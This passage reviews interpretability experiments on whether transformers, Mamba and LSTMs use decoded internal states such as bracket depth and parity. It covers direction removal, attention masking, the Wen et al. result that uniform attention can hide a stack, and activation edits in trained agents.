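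Removing 100 directions did not erase the information about depth, and removing 100 random directions was itself destructive, so Jiang also compared the losses in accuracy after removing 32. The transformer lost 0.83 of its accuracy above chance, compared with 0.04 for random removal, and Mamba lost 0.56, compared with 0.03. The LSTM lost 0.57, but this result is less convincing because it lost 0.28 under random removal. These results show that the networks rely on the 32 removed directions, but they don't show what the networks would do without any information about depth.

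Erasing a state is harder in larger networks. In Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, whose layers have 768 dimensions, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 directions. On parity, the partial erasure reduced performance by 0.71 in Pythia and 0.89 in Mamba, while random removal reduced it by at most 0.024. Removing a single direction from the same Mamba network had barely reduced performance.

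### Does a bracket transformer use depth?

Sharma and colleagues reached a different conclusion about depth. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to predict the next bracket, and measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening bracket. Probes could read both depth and distance, the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. In their harder tasks, with up to 40 bracket types and a maximum depth of 18, removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy.

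Removing two distance directions also did not lower accuracy, while removing two random directions, out of 64, lowered it by 0.197 on average. Removing eight distance directions lowered accuracy by 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random ones. Accuracy therefore depended much less on the directions the probes had found than on random ones.

Attention was far more important. In the second layer, about 98% of each closing bracket's attention went to the matching opening bracket. Sharma and colleagues masked this one connection, so that the head could attend to every earlier symbol except the matching bracket. Accuracy fell by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 when they masked a random connection. Accuracy dropped to about 0.05 with 20 bracket types and to between 0.02 and 0.03 with 40 types, the same as guessing the type. A random connection is a weak control, since it carries hardly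 any attention. But the fall to guessing level shows that these networks had no other way to determine which bracket to close.

The evidence that the networks don't use depth is weaker. Sharma and colleagues don't report training a new probe after the removal, and Jiang's results suggest that such a probe might well have recovered the depth. The comparison is imperfect because Jiang's networks had learned to output depth, while Sharma's had learned to predict brackets.

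Their results also show that this kind of removal can miss information the network uses. A probe of the final layer identified the top of the stack with 100% accuracy, yet removing its direction did far less damage than masking the connection. Sharma and colleagues infer that the networks use the top of the stack in the attention pattern rather than in the activations. But the output layer receives only the final activations, so they must contain the type of bracket to close. The removal must have left enough of that information for the network to keep working, and the same could be true of depth.

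Another problem is that the probes read the output of the final layer, after the attention heads have found the matching bracket, so removing depth there cannot show whether attention used it. Sharma and colleagues tested this separately by intervening on queries and keys, the two sets of vectors that an attention head compares to determine where to attend. They translated the probes' directions into these vectors, removed them and recalculated the attention. Removing eight dimensions reduced attention to the matching bracket by 0.78, and removing 32 reduced it by 0.89. Keeping only the probes' directions also impaired this attention.

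They conclude that attention probably uses the information the probes decode, although the output doesn't need it afterwards. This is plausible, but they compared these losses with the small effects of removing the information from the final activations, not with the effects of removing random directions from the queries and keys. That control would matter here because removing eight random directions did a lot of damage elsewhere in the same networks.

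The accuracy measure also excludes the predictions for which depth is most useful. In these strings, no bracket can close when the stack is empty and none can open when it is full, so a network needs to detect both states. A network that did not track depth could still predict the right type for every closing bracket.

### Why an attention pattern is not enough

The masking experiment was informative even though the attention pattern in these transformers looks just like a stack, because attention patterns can be misleading even for Dyck languages. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that a two-layer transformer can generate correctly nested strings of any length while attending equally to every earlier symbol.

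A transformer can predict closing brackets with uniform attention if the vectors for matching brackets cancel out. Suppose the first layer labels every bracket with its type and depth, and the second layer adds up one vector for each bracket. In the prefix `([]`, the vectors for `[` and `]` add up to zero, which leaves only the vector for `(`, so the next closing bracket has to be `)`. With several open brackets, the sum contains a vector for each, and the deepest one must be closed first. Wen and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a two-layer transformer with this kind of first layer can be optimal at every length only if matching brackets balance in this way. Such a network depends on depth throughout, but its uniform attention pattern would not reveal this.

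Trained networks also reach very different solutions. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from 40 random initialisations on strings with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models were at least 97% accurate, but most attention patterns did not look like a stack. They measured the difference between two patterns by summing the squared differences between their attention weights. On one test string, the trained networks' patterns differed by an average of 2.20 with positional encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

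A finding about one network may not apply to another that performs equally well. One of Sharma and colleagues' networks did its matching in the first layer instead of the second. In a similar experiment on subject–verb agreement, masking the second layer's connection from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three networks, but the fourth failed only when the connections in both layers were masked.

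### Writing in a different state

Instead of removing the state, an experimenter can replace it and check whether the network acts on the new one. Allchin edited agents' activations along the direction a probe had decoded. In the parity game, for example, an agent with the last move should play 0 if the state is even and 1 if it is odd. If an edit changes the decoded state from even to odd, an agent that uses the state should switch from 0 to 1. Allchin counted how often the agent's preferred action became the one the automaton's transitions predict, and made random edits of the same size for comparison.

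| Agents | Share of predicted actions after the edit | After a random edit |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trained with an extra loss for predicting the true state | 0.32–0.68 | 0.00–0.21 |
| Five trained on reward alone, in ends_with_101 | 0.04–0.47 | 0.04–0.07 |

The first group's actions clearly depended on the decoded direction. The agents in the second group had to make the string end in 101. They had a planning gap, meaning that the state was readable but they played badly. Three of the five responded more to the edit than to random edits, so an agent with a planning gap may still use the state. The other two responded no more to the edit than to random ones.

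That does not prove those two ignored the state. If a network stores *y* twice and the edit changes only one copy, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), a combination that never occurs in normal play. Later layers may then rely on the unchanged copy. An agent that plays badly might also use the state to choose a wrong action, which this test would not count. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) lists similar explanations for a failed edit, including a state encoded across many directions and a probe that finds only some of the directions that matter.

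An edit can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use the edited feature. *Refit the Probe* cites earlier research in which an edit did this through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. Allchin's random edits rule out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would produce the predicted action, but they don't rule out an effect through a dormant pathway.

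Replacing the whole activation vector with one from another input avoids having to find the right direction. Jiang did this in the second-to-last layer of Mamba-130M, at the position where the network gives its answer. On parity, the replacement moved the network's preference 97.5% of the way to the answer for the other input, even though the rest of the sequence was unchanged. The vector at that position is thus nearly sufficient to determine the answer. But the vector contains everything the network has stored there, so the experiment doesn't show which part had the effect.

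The effect can also depend on which output the experimenter measures. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* swapped whole activation vectors in a language model that was reasoning in writing. The swaps often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap.
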